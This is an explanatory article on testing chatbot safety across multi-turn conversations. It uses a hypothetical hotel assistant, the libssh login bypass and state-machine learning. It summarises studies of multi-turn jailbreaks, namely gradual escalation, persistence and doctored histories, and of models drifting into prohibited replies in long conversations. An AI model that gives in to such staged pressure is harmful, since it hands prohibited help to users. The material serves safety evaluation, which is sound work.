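# Testing the safety of AI conversations as stateful systems

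## Why a conversation can fail when every single message passes

Stateful testing deals with software whose response to a message depends on earlier messages. Engineers developed its methods on network protocols, login systems and bank cards. Chatbots are also stateful, because each reply depends on everything the chatbot and the user have already written. A chatbot may refuse a request sent on its own but grant the same request several messages into a conversation. Much chatbot safety testing still sends each message in a new conversation, so it cannot reveal a failure that takes three messages to appear.

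### How a chat model receives a conversation

A large language model, the program inside a chatbot, takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. When a user sends a third message, the chat application combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the first two messages, each followed by its reply, and the new message into one long input, and the model computes its answer from all of it. A user message and its reply make up a turn, and the turns so far make up the history. Some applications shorten a long history, or add search results and notes from older conversations, but in all of them earlier replies feed into later ones.

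A model's earlier replies matter for safety because they are part of what it responds to. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing that a model reads earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, so a conversation that has already drifted is harder to correct. If the model makes a small concession in turn two, that reply is still in the input at turn five.

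A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse requests that their policies prohibit, but a refusal is text like any other reply and doesn't prevent the model from complying later. If the user asks again, the model generates a new reply from a longer history that includes the refusal. A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method under which ChatGPT may give a partial or high-level answer and leave out the unsafe detail.

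Operators usually add protections around the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller models that scan messages and block some of them. The system under test is the model, prompts, tools and filters deployed together. Developers often publish results for the model without these layers, and the finished product can behave differently.

### A hotel assistant that gives away a room number

A hypothetical hotel has a chat assistant that must not disclose a guest's room number to an unverified user. A tester can send it three types of message: a general question, such as one about breakfast (G), a claim to be a relative of the guest (C), and a request for the guest's room number (R). When the tester sends them in separate conversations, the assistant answers G helpfully, replies politely to C without disclosing anything, and refuses R, so all three tests pass. But when the tester sends C,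 G and R in that order within one conversation, the assistant gives the room number.

None of the three messages verifies anybody, so the assistant should refuse R regardless of which messages came before it. The request in the failing conversation differs only in its position from the one the assistant refused before.

A tester using isolated prompts sends each one as the first message of a new conversation. For the hotel, that makes three tests. But three message types can form 3 conversations of one turn, 9 of two turns and 27 of three. Of these 39 conversations, 13 end in R, and the isolated test checks only one of them. Adding a thousand paraphrases of R would check the assistant's wording more thoroughly, but every paraphrase would still arrive in the first turn. Testing every sequence soon becomes impractical, because there are 88,572 possible conversations of up to ten turns, and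 real users send far more than three types of message.

Researchers commonly test only the first turn. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* describes isolated queries as the typical way to evaluate safety, and reports that models can fail quickly in structured conversations even when they look robust in these tests.

### Stateless and stateful software

Software engineers call a system stateless if the same input always produces the same response, and stateful if an earlier input can change the response to a later one. Radboud University's *Security of Protocols & other Stateful Systems using automata learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a PDF viewer as an example of a stateless system and a cash machine as an example of a stateful one. Opening one file in the viewer doesn't affect how the next one opens, but withdrawing 100 euros changes the account,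 so a second identical request may get a different response. Stateful systems are harder to test because the tester has to vary both the inputs and their order.

A chat model can be described as stateless or stateful, depending on what counts as its input. If the input is the entire history, the model is stateless, apart from the randomness in how most systems choose words. But a user sends one message at a time, so to the user the conversation is stateful. A tester with direct access to the model can work either way, by holding the conversation turn by turn or by writing a history, including replies the model never gave, and asking for the next reply.

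A security flaw made public in 2018 shows how a stateful program can pass one-message tests and still be insecure. SSH is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection, and libssh is a library for building SSH clients and servers. In a normal login, the client asks to authenticate, and the server checks the credentials and then sends a success message. The client can then open a channel for sending commands. According to libssh's security notice, *Authentication bypass in server code* (CVE-2018-10933), a client could send the success message itself instead of the authentication request, and the server would treat it as logged in without having seen any credentials.

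Peter Winter-Smith, a researcher at the security company NCC Group, read the library's code and explains in *Technical Advisory* how this happened. The library used a table to match each incoming message type to a function. The server ran whichever function the table listed, without checking whether a server should ever receive that type of message. The function for the success message set the session's state to "authenticated", which only recorded a successful login in a client but granted the login in a server. When a request to open a channel arrived later, the server checked only whether the state was "authenticated", so the check passed.

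A tester who sent each message alone on a new connection would have seen nothing wrong. The server correctly refused a request to open a channel. The success message changed the state, but the function that handled it sent no reply. The failure became visible only when the channel request followed the success message. Both messages were well-formed, and each had a proper use elsewhere in the protocol.

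Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaw in Libssh Grants Admin Control to Servers* reported that the flaw affected every version from 0.6 onwards and was four years old when it came to light. Winter-Smith told the libssh team on 25 June 2018, and the team released corrected versions on 16 October, with stricter rules about which state changes a message may cause. Winter-Smith also noted that some servers built on the library might escape the bypass because they kept their own session records. A real login would have filled in those records, and without them the server could fail to work for an intruder. Whether the flaw led to a break-in therefore depended on the application around the library, just as a chatbot's behaviour depends on more than its model.

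In libssh, the state was a named variable that a programmer could look up and protect. But the language model behind the hotel assistant has no variable called "verified" that turned true after message C, so a tester has to work out from the replies which histories the system treats differently.

### How testers work with software that remembers

Fuzzing means sending a program many generated or altered inputs to try to provoke a crash or other failure. The best-known fuzzers suit stateless software, and *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (Daniele, 2024) lists their limitations when the target has memory. The popular fuzzer AFL and its descendants restart the target after every message, so the program is always in its initial state when it receives a message, and the fuzzer cannot reach deeper states. These fuzzers also cannot change the order of messages. A set of isolated prompts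 has both limitations because every prompt starts a new conversation.

Daniele describes a simple way around the restart, which is to send a fixed series of opening messages that bring the program to a chosen state and begin fuzzing there. For the hotel, the tester would send C and G each time and then try many versions of R. Fuzzers made for stateful systems also alter whole sequences, which matters for faults that arise from a relation between messages. If a fault needs three particular messages in a row, a tester who examines only the code that handles the second will miss it.

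Another approach, model-based testing, derives tests from a description of how the system behaves or should behave. Here "model" means something like a diagram of states and permitted steps, not a language model. For the hotel, the description could be the single rule that R leads to a refusal until a verification has taken place, and a program could generate sequences that try to break it. Where no description exists, a tester can try to build one from the system's responses. According to Radboud University, fuzzing sends strange inputs, while learning a system's states takes strange sequences of normal inputs. The failing hotel conversation is such a sequence, and none of its messages would look out of place in ordinary traffic.

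Every approach uses a harness, a reset, an oracle and a budget. The harness is the program that translates between the tester's abstract messages and the real system. It turns the letter C into a sentence about being the guest's sister, and sorts the assistant's reply into a category such as "refused" or "disclosed". The reset returns the system to its starting point before the next test, which for a chatbot usually means opening a new conversation. The oracle determines whether a test passed. In the hotel example it can simply search the replies for the room number, but few real policies are so easy to check. The budget is the limit on turns, conversations, queries or tokens (the fragments of words in which language models process text). A tester limited to 30 conversations has to choose which of the 39 short hotel sequences to run.

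### What developers have reported about long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rate, but its statement is still strong evidence that the problem occurs in practice, since a company has little reason to volunteer a fault in its own product.

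Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed above 95 percent reliability in a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company based these conversations on real situations and selected them because failure was likely. This suggests a large improvement, at least on those subjects.

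In December 2025, Anthropic published figures on how its models handle suicide and self-harm in single messages and in conversations. It tested the models without the Claude app's usual system prompt. The third column below comes from a test in which a model had to continue a real conversation that an older Claude model had started, sometimes badly.

| Model | Appropriate replies to single high-risk messages | Appropriate handling of multi-turn scenarios | Appropriate continuation of an older model's conversation |
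|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1's drop of some 41 points across its row can't be attributed to length alone, because the multi-turn test used different scenarios and stricter marking, which also covered whether the model asked clarifying questions and avoided refusing too much. Comparing models within a column is more reliable because they all took the same test. On single messages, the three models score within 1.5 points of one another. The spread is 30 points in multi-turn scenarios and 55 in the inherited conversations. Somebody who had seen only the single-message scores would have thought the models about equally safe.

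Later results are consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document of test results released with them in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn testing.

Until early 2026, OpenAI's multi-turn tests for mental health used fixed dialogues and scored only one reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a replacement in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes and every reply is scored. The published score is the share of replies that comply with policy. A conversation of twenty replies with one violation would therefore score 95 percent, even though the user received a prohibited answer.

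In the hotel example, the right answer to R never changes, but the assistant's behaviour slips. Some of the newer tests cover conversations in which the right answer itself changes, because something the user wrote earlier gives an ordinary request a dangerous meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation does. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations of this type improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

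The same announcement introduced "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. OpenAI added them because a risk may show only when two conversations are read together. Because the notes carry over, opening a new conversation may no longer be a complete reset, and a test that triggers a note could alter the result of the next test on the same account.

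## What counts as the state of a conversation

People who test chat systems use the word "state" for four different things: the text of the conversation, the numbers inside the model, the records that the application keeps, and a label that the tester invents. Two conversations can match in one of these and differ in another. For example, two guests can send a hotel's chat assistant identical messages and get different answers because only one of them has logged in. A tester who looks only at the text would attribute the difference to chance.

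### Four meanings of state

The visible history is the list of messages and replies so far. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, which are conversations built to get a prohibited reply. It denotes the history by H and treats each reply as a function of the newest message and the history before it. The history grows with every turn, so if each history counted as a separate state, no conversation would return to an earlier state.

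The model's activations are the numbers that its layers compute while it processes the history. When the weights are fixed, the input text determines the activations, so they contain no information about the conversation that isn't already in the input. Researchers study them because they may indicate how close the model is to refusing before it writes anything. Only people with access to the model's internals can read them.

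The application stores data outside the model, including the login record, the hotel's booking database, tool results and any notes kept from earlier conversations. The "authenticated" variable in libssh was this kind of state. A new conversation may not reset this data, so a clean start can require a fresh account or a restored database.

An abstract state is a label, such as "the user has claimed to be a relative", that the tester gives to a set of conversation histories. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to it. The label is useful if the histories under it lead to the same behaviour.

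### When two histories are in the same state

In automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines with memory, two conversation histories lead to the same state if every further series of messages produces the same series of outputs after both. A single series of messages that produces different outputs proves that the states differ.

Suppose the hotel assistant gives out the room number once a guest has claimed to be a relative (C) and later asked a general question (G). A Mealy machine, in which each input in each state gives one output and one next state, can describe this behaviour in full:

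| Current state | General question (G) | Claim to be a relative (C) | Request for room number (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no claim yet | Helpful answer, stay in 0 | Polite reply, go to 1 | Refusal, stay in 0 |
| 1: claim made | Helpful answer, go to 2 | Polite reply, stay in 1 | Refusal, stay in 1 |
| 2: claim, then general question | Helpful answer, stay in 2 | Polite reply, stay in 2 | Room number, stay in 2 |

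A conversation that has just opened and one consisting of G, R, G are both in state 0. A new conversation and one that contains only C are in different states, but if the tester sends R, the assistant refuses in both. If the tester instead sends G and then R, the assistant refuses in one and gives the room number in the other. A tester who looks only at the next reply can therefore miss a difference in state.

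Whether two histories count as the same state also depends on the harness. Adding a fourth message type, such as a booking reference, might reveal differences between histories that G, C and R cannot. If the harness compares the exact wording of replies, almost every history will seem to produce a different state, while if it records only "disclosed" or "not disclosed", many will seem to produce the same one. The stored data must also match at the start of both runs, because otherwise differences in the replies could come from the accounts rather than the conversations.

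A tester can prove that two states differ, but because no one can test every continuation, proving that they are equal requires assuming a limit on the number of states. In a machine with n states, n − 1 messages are always enough to separate two states that differ. The hotel machine has three states, and the two messages G and R separated the pair that was hardest to tell apart.

Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same history and message may lead to a refusal once and a disclosure the next time. The test then has to compare probabilities. Histories h and h′ are in the same state if, for every series of messages m₁ … mₖ and every series of outputs o₁ … oₖ,

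P(o₁ … oₖ | h, m₁ … mₖ) = P(o₁ … oₖ | h′, m₁ … mₖ).

The formula compares whole series because the rates at each turn can match while the series differ. Suppose R is sent twice, and the assistant discloses half the time at each turn after either history. If it always repeats its first decision after h but decides independently each time after h′, the chance of at least one disclosure is 50 percent after h and 75 percent after h′.

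Measured probabilities never match exactly, so a tester has to allow some gap between histories that count as the same state. With an allowance of five percentage points, a history with a 2 percent chance of disclosure matches one with a 6 percent chance, and that one matches a history with a 10 percent chance, but the first and last don't match each other. The tester must decide where to separate them. Small samples make this harder. If the true chances are 1 and 5 percent, ten tries from each history will produce no disclosure a little over half the time.

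### The claim that safety depends on state

The argument has three premises. The first is that each reply depends on the history, which is true of any chat system by construction. The second is empirical: some histories make a prohibited reply to the same final message more likely. The third is that a user who can only type messages can produce such histories. If all three hold, a system can pass every isolated test and still fail in conversation.

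The stronger claim that testers should keep track of states also requires that steering a conversation into a risky state produce failures that the same number of fresh attempts would not. Otherwise, testers could just send each prompt more often.

### Changing the history and keeping the question

The most direct way to test the effect of history is to keep the last message fixed and change the messages before it. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports such an experiment. Its method, STAR, uses a helper model to write each message. GPT-4o scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a conversation that reaches 5 within seven turns counts as a failure.

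The researchers took histories built by STAR and either shuffled the order of the earlier passages, cut each passage to 30 or 50 percent of its length, kept only the last one or two, or inserted a refusal. Shuffling, cutting, and inserting a refusal at any position all lowered compliance with the unchanged final request. A refusal had the most effect when it came late in the history or replaced the opening passage.

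The original and altered histories were in different states by the test of sameness, because the model responded differently to the same message after each. Shuffling is weaker evidence of this than inserting a refusal, which leaves the rest of the story intact. Shuffling also makes the story incoherent, and a model may comply less with incoherent text whatever its order. Keeping the last two passages produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, so the effect of length was also irregular.

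STAR's researchers also tested the method with one part removed at a time, using the small open model Llama-3-8B as the target and the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the accumulated history reduced the failure rate by 25.5 percentage points, more than any other change. The rate fell by 19.7 points without the retries, 17.8 without the role that STAR assigned to the target, 14.7 without the feedback used to keep a conversation on course, and 11.6 without the softer rewording of the request.

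Accumulated history made a real difference in the paper's tests, but most of the failures didn't require it. The complete method reached 94 percent on this test set, and about 68 percent of the requests still ended in failure without any history. The runs without history kept the role, the rewording and the repeated tries. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the failures rely fundamentally on accumulated history.

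Measurements inside Llama-3-8B support this. Earlier research had identified a direction in language models' activations that is associated with refusing, and had shown that suppressing it stops models from refusing. In the final layer, the activations measured 2.35 along this direction when the model received the plain harmful request. They measured 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94 percent of the fall came with the first turn, when the conversation had hardly any history. The change looks more like a sudden drop caused by a well-chosen opening than a gradual decline. A low value isn't in itself a sign of failure, because harmless technical discussions and creative writing also score low.

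These results have three limits. Newer models have since overtaken all five targets (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 3 models). The researchers examined the internals of only the smallest one. Finally, when a target fully or partly refused, STAR replaced the refusal in the conversation history with a harmless substitute. A developer who sends the model a complete history can do this, but someone typing into a chat window cannot. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that history matters than that ordinary users can reach the dangerous histories.

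### Persistence, escalation and order

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), an August review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, includes experiments that come closer to what a user can do. They compared three ways of pursuing the same harmful requests. In the first, the attacker made the request once. In the second, the attacker reworded the request after each refusal, up to ten times in the same conversation. In the third, the attacker began with safe, related topics and gradually moved towards the request, using an existing method called FITD (foot in the door). The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one reply counted as a failure.

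| Target model | One direct request | Persistent retries | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added between 2 and 6 points, and escalation added at least 39. Both had a limit of ten turns, so the length of the conversation can't explain the difference.

The success rate for persistence is strikingly low. If each retry on Llama-3 had an independent 34 percent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 98 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 37 percent. One reason may be that the model almost always refuses some requests. Each refusal also probably stayed in the history and made the next one more likely, as the refusals that STAR inserted did.

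The escalation figures depend on one judge, GPT-4o, which counted a score of 4 or 5 as a failure. This matters particularly for FITD, whose success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8 to 17.6 percent when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Judges can disagree about whether the reply at the end of a gradual conversation is a violation or harmless.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues varied the order of the messages. They asked preparatory questions, each rated for harmfulness, followed by one of 50 harmful target requests. The questions either became more harmful, stayed mild, or covered the whole range of ratings in a mixed order. The number of turns was the same each time.

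| Target model | Rising | Mild throughout | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising order did best or tied for best on every model. Its lead was large on Llama-3, but on Gemma-2-9B it beat the mixed order by only three requests out of 50. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked just as well. These are all old open models. The rising order also has a built-in advantage because its most harmful preparatory question always comes directly before the target request, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the whole order from that of the last question.

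Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of its history a successful attack needs. They took the attacker's messages from a successful conversation, dropped the earliest ones, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. They defined the effective horizon as the shortest remaining series that reached about the same score as the original. It averaged roughly half the length of the original series. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the final message alone. For 111 successful five-turn attacks produced by the attack generator X-Teaming, the effective horizon averaged 51 percent, or between two and three messages.

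So the early turns often had no effect on the target's state that mattered for the outcome, although a few recent turns usually did. The estimate may be somewhat low because replies are random, each shortened version was another chance to succeed, and the researchers counted the shortest one that did. Wei and colleagues also point out that the dropped messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask later. In that case, the early turns helped mainly by informing the attacker rather than by changing the target's state.

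### Are extra attempts enough?

A user who sends ten messages has ten chances to get a bad reply. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1 percent chance per attempt, which grows to about 60 percent over 90 attempts. Multi-turn attacks might succeed mainly because they include many attempts, with the conversation history having little effect.

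Their own experiment shows how much repetition alone can change the result. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B a hundred times without changing the wording. In their main test, an evaluator that checked whether replies were specific and convincing had found no failures for these plain requests. With a hundred replies per request, it found failures for half of them. Llama 2 is an old model, and picking from a hundred replies also gives an evaluator more chances to raise a false alarm. But a single refusal was clearly a poor guide to what the model would do on the next try.

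Headline comparisons often fail to separate the effect of conversation history from the effect of repeated attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86 percent success over five turns against 35 percent for a single turn, and credits the gradual, adaptive conversation. Yet five independent attempts at 35 percent each would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent, as the persistence results show, so the history may still have had an effect, but the gap alone is not evidence that it did.

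Zhang and colleagues tested the objection by limiting how much each attack could search. They ran five attack methods with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges, then again with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The three methods that rely on restarting or backtracking lost between 12 and 36 points, depending on the target. The other two, FITD and Crescendo, escalate within one conversation. FITD lost at most 7.5 points, and Crescendo's results changed by no more than about 5 points in either direction. Extra search therefore accounts for much of some methods' success but very little of others'.

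Giving an attacker more than one turn against a tool-using AI agent made little difference in *David vs. Goliath* (2026). The attacker, which was trained by trial and error, reached a peak success rate of 77.4 percent on the hardest tasks with up to three turns. A version limited to one message, but with a larger allowance of tokens, reached 73.1 percent.

On the other side, *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single-turn and multi-turn attacks one attempt each and found more failures in the multi-turn ones. However, a different program wrote the single-turn prompts, so better wording could explain part of the difference. The persistence experiment by Li and colleagues controls for the number of turns, but its retries all took place in one conversation, where earlier refusals could make later ones more likely. A fairer test would compare escalation with retries that each start a new conversation, using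 the same number of messages and the same judge. Until somebody runs that comparison widely, the premise that steering works better than fresh attempts has good support for certain methods and models but remains unproven as a general rule.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, treats success in one attempt, in many attempts and over many turns as three separate quantities. It recommends that researchers report both the per-attempt and the cumulative success rate. The per-attempt rate is more informative for this dispute, because it should stay constant if each turn is just another independent attempt with the same chance of success.

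### Long pressure

Salmani and Lewis measured such a rate in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026). A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a classifier marked every reply as safe or unsafe. Across three open models and two goals, 85 to 100 percent of first replies were safe. The share fell to between 38 and 61 percent by the sixth reply and to between 15 and 44 percent by the 51st.

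If the attempts had been independent, the line would have been flat. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time while the model's replies got worse, so the user didn't simply become more blatant. Salmani and Lewis caution that a mild message can still serve a harmful goal, and that their design doesn't isolate a cause because conversation length, repetition and earlier concessions all increased together.

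*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small test of newer models, set an attacking model against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four conversations ended with the target failing, three in the first round and one in the second. In the others, the targets settled into refusing by rounds six to ten.

The two studies' different stopping rules explain part of the contrast. Owiredu-Ashley ended a conversation at its first failure, so only models that had kept refusing reached the later rounds. Salmani and Lewis carried on after a failure, so one early concession could affect dozens of later replies. Fifteen conversations are also too few to say much about any of the three models. Still, the pattern fits the results on inserted refusals: a history of refusing or complying tends to produce more of the same.

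### Drift without an attacker

In all these experiments, a person or program was trying to make the model fail. Drift is a change in behaviour that happens over a conversation without anyone trying to cause it, as when OpenAI saw its safeguards weaken in long, distressed conversations. A tester studying deliberate pressure may search for the worst history that a user can reach, but finding a rare, serious failure this way reveals little about how often ordinary users meet one. Studying drift therefore requires conversations that resemble ordinary use, in realistic proportions.

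*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in a model's activations along a direction that separates its usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. The researchers had the open model Qwen 3 32B hold 100 conversations in each of four areas, with GPT-5 playing the user. The activations stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing help, but moved far out of it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

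The subject of a conversation thus mattered a great deal, and length alone did not produce the large shifts. Other models have also drifted without a human partner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

Neither result measures how often safety failures occur. A model can leave its usual persona and still refuse what it should refuse, and GPT-5 may not behave like a real troubled user when it plays one. The activations show where drift is likely, which gives a tester a reason to sample emotional and philosophical conversations more heavily. The tester still has to check the replies themselves for policy violations.

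## Learning a state machine by sending messages

A tester who has no description of a system's states can use a program to work them out. The program sends a series of messages, records the replies, resets the system and sends another series, chosen based on the replies so far. Researchers call this active state inference or model learning, and also protocol state fuzzing when they apply it to security protocols. The program doesn't need access to the system's code. It produces a state machine that the tester can search for paths that shouldn't exist, such as one that leads to a guest's room number without verification.

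### The hotel assistant as a Mealy machine

*Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) defines a Mealy machine as a tuple (I, O, Q, q₀, δ, λ), where I, O and Q are finite sets of inputs, outputs and states, and q₀ is the initial state. For each state and input, δ gives the next state and λ gives the output.

For the hotel assistant, I consists of the general question (G), the claim to be a relative (C) and the request for the room number (R). O consists of the four replies in the table below. Suppose the assistant works as described earlier, except that when it refuses R just after a claim, it also drops the claim, so the user has to make it again.

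| State | G | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0: no claim | Helpful answer, stay in s0 | Polite reply, go to s1 | Refusal, stay in s0 |
| s1: claim just made | Helpful answer, go to s2 | Polite reply, stay in s1 | Refusal, go to s0 |
| s2: claim treated as settled | Helpful answer, stay in s2 | Polite reply, stay in s2 | Room number, stay in s2 |

In this notation, δ(s1, R) = s0 and λ(s1, R) = refusal. The learning program, or learner, is given the list of inputs and a way to reset the assistant, but not the states, δ or λ. Two machines are equivalent if they give the same series of outputs for every series of inputs. The learner succeeds when the machine it builds is equivalent to the assistant's.

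### How L* builds a machine

Sending messages and watching the replies is not enough to learn a state machine efficiently. Suppose an assistant gave out the room number only after one particular series of ten messages. With three message types, there are 59,049 possible series, and each failed attempt rules out only one. According to Vaandrager, Moore posed the problem of learning finite machines in 1956 and proved that it is inherently exponential.

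Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, got round this by allowing the learner a second kind of question. The algorithm, called L*, uses two:

- In a membership query, the learner resets the system, sends a series of messages and records the outputs. The name comes from Angluin's original setting, where the answer was whether a string belonged to a set.
- In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete machine, its hypothesis, to a teacher who knows the real one. The teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, which is a series of messages for which the two machines give different outputs.

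No such teacher exists for a real system, so testers have to use a substitute. Even so, *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), a paper on the software library LearnLib, describes Angluin's framework as the usual basis of active learning.

The learner keeps its results in an observation table. Each row stands for an opening, which is a series of messages sent after a reset, and each column stands for a continuation. Each entry is the system's last output when it receives the opening followed by the continuation. The upper part of the table holds a set S of openings, which at first contains only the empty series, ε. The lower part holds every opening in S extended by one message. At first, the table has one column for each single message.

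Two openings with different rows lead to different states. If their rows match, the learner provisionally assumes that they lead to the same state. The table must have two properties before the learner can build a machine on that assumption.

A table is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If a row doesn't, some message leads to a state that the learner hasn't listed yet, so the learner moves that row's opening to the upper part and extends it too.

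A table is consistent if any two openings in the upper part with the same row still have matching rows after the learner adds the same message to both. If the new rows differ, the two openings had already reached different states, so the learner adds a column to separate them. This column's continuation is the added message followed by the continuation for which the rows differed.

Once the table is closed and consistent, the learner builds a hypothesis from it. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state. Message a leads from the state of opening w to the state whose row matches the row for w followed by a, and the output is the entry for w in column a. If the teacher answers with a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its shorter beginnings to S, fills in the new entries and repeats the checks. Every counterexample produces at least one new state, so a machine with n states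 takes at most n hypotheses.

### L* on the hotel assistant

The first table needs the 3 conversations of one message and the 9 conversations of two.

| Opening | G | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Helpful answer | Polite reply | Refusal |
| G | Helpful answer | Polite reply | Refusal |
| C | Helpful answer | Polite reply | Refusal |
| R | Helpful answer | Polite reply | Refusal |

All four rows match, so the table is closed and consistent. The first hypothesis therefore has one state, in which the assistant refuses every R, whatever came before. A tester who sends only isolated prompts would reach the same conclusion, because no single message can separate s0 from s1.

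The teacher rejects the hypothesis with the counterexample C, G, R. The hypothesis predicts a polite reply, a helpful answer and a refusal, but the assistant's last reply gives the room number. The learner adds C; C, G; and C, G, R to the upper part of the table. The row for C, G differs from the earlier ones because its entry under R is "room number".

This makes the table inconsistent. The openings ε and C still have the same row, but adding G to each gives "G" and "C, G", whose rows differ in column R. The learner therefore adds the continuation "G, then R". It produces a refusal after ε and the room number after C, so it separates s0 from s1. The next table leaves out columns G and C, which have the same entry in every row.

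| Opening | R | G, then R | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Refusal | Refusal | s0 |
| C | Refusal | Room number | s1 |
| C, G | Room number | Room number | s2 |
| C, G, R | Room number | Room number | s2 |
| G | Refusal | Refusal | s0 |
| R | Refusal | Refusal | s0 |
| C, C | Refusal | Room number | s1 |
| C, R | Refusal | Refusal | s0 |
| Five longer openings that begin with C, G | Room number | Room number | s2 |

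This table is closed and consistent, and it gives a hypothesis with three states and all their transitions. For example, the row for C, R matches the row for ε, so a refused request in s1 takes the assistant back to s0. The hypothesis is equivalent to the real machine, and the learner stops.

The full table has 52 entries, which correspond to 48 of the 1,092 possible conversations of up to six messages. If the learner stores every reply rather than only the last, 27 conversations are enough, because the longer ones contain the shorter ones.

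### Replacing the teacher with tests

The hotel run depended on somebody supplying C, G, R. A tester who doesn't know the answer has to find a counterexample by sending more messages and comparing the replies with the hypothesis. Chow's W-method, published in 1978, does this systematically. Each test series has three parts:

1. A known route to a state of the hypothesis, followed in most tests by one message from there, so that the tests together cover every transition.
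2. A series of arbitrary messages, in case the real system has states that the hypothesis lacks.
3. A continuation that identifies the state by its outputs, as "G, then R" does for s0 and s1.

The tester has to decide how long the middle part may be. If the hypothesis has n states and the tester assumes that the real system has at most m, the middle part runs through every series of up to m − n messages, where m − n is the depth. If all the tests pass, the hypothesis is correct as long as the system has no more than m states, but it may still be wrong if the system has more.

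The first hotel hypothesis shows how much the result depends on this assumption. It has only one state, so there is nothing to identify and the third part is empty. At depth 1, the tester assumes that the assistant has at most two states and sends every series of up to two messages, which are the 12 conversations already in the table. They all pass, so the learner stops with a machine that contains no failure. At depth 2, the tester allows for three states and also sends the 27 series of three messages. Only the series C, G, R contradicts the hypothesis.

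The number of tests grows quickly with depth. For the final three-state hypothesis, the W-method gives 17 different test series at depth 0, 52 at depth 1 and 157 at depth 2. The number roughly triples each time because there are three message types. Vaandrager explains that, in general, a tester with k inputs may need kᵈ combinations to find d missing states, whereas the number of membership queries grows only linearly with the inputs and quadratically with the states. Checking a hypothesis is therefore much harder than forming one. In 2017, Vaandrager put the practical limit at roughly 100 inputs, a serious restriction for chat systems, where users can phrase a message in endless ways.

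### From bank cards to TLS

Vaandrager's review describes some early uses of the method on real devices. Researchers tested a card reader for internet banking by building a Lego robot to press the reader's keys. One version of the reader was a four-state machine with a security flaw. The machine learned from the next version had three states and no such flaw. Another team learned models of Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards, using 855 to 1,696 queries per card. These models had four to eight states and showed some oddities but no security problems.

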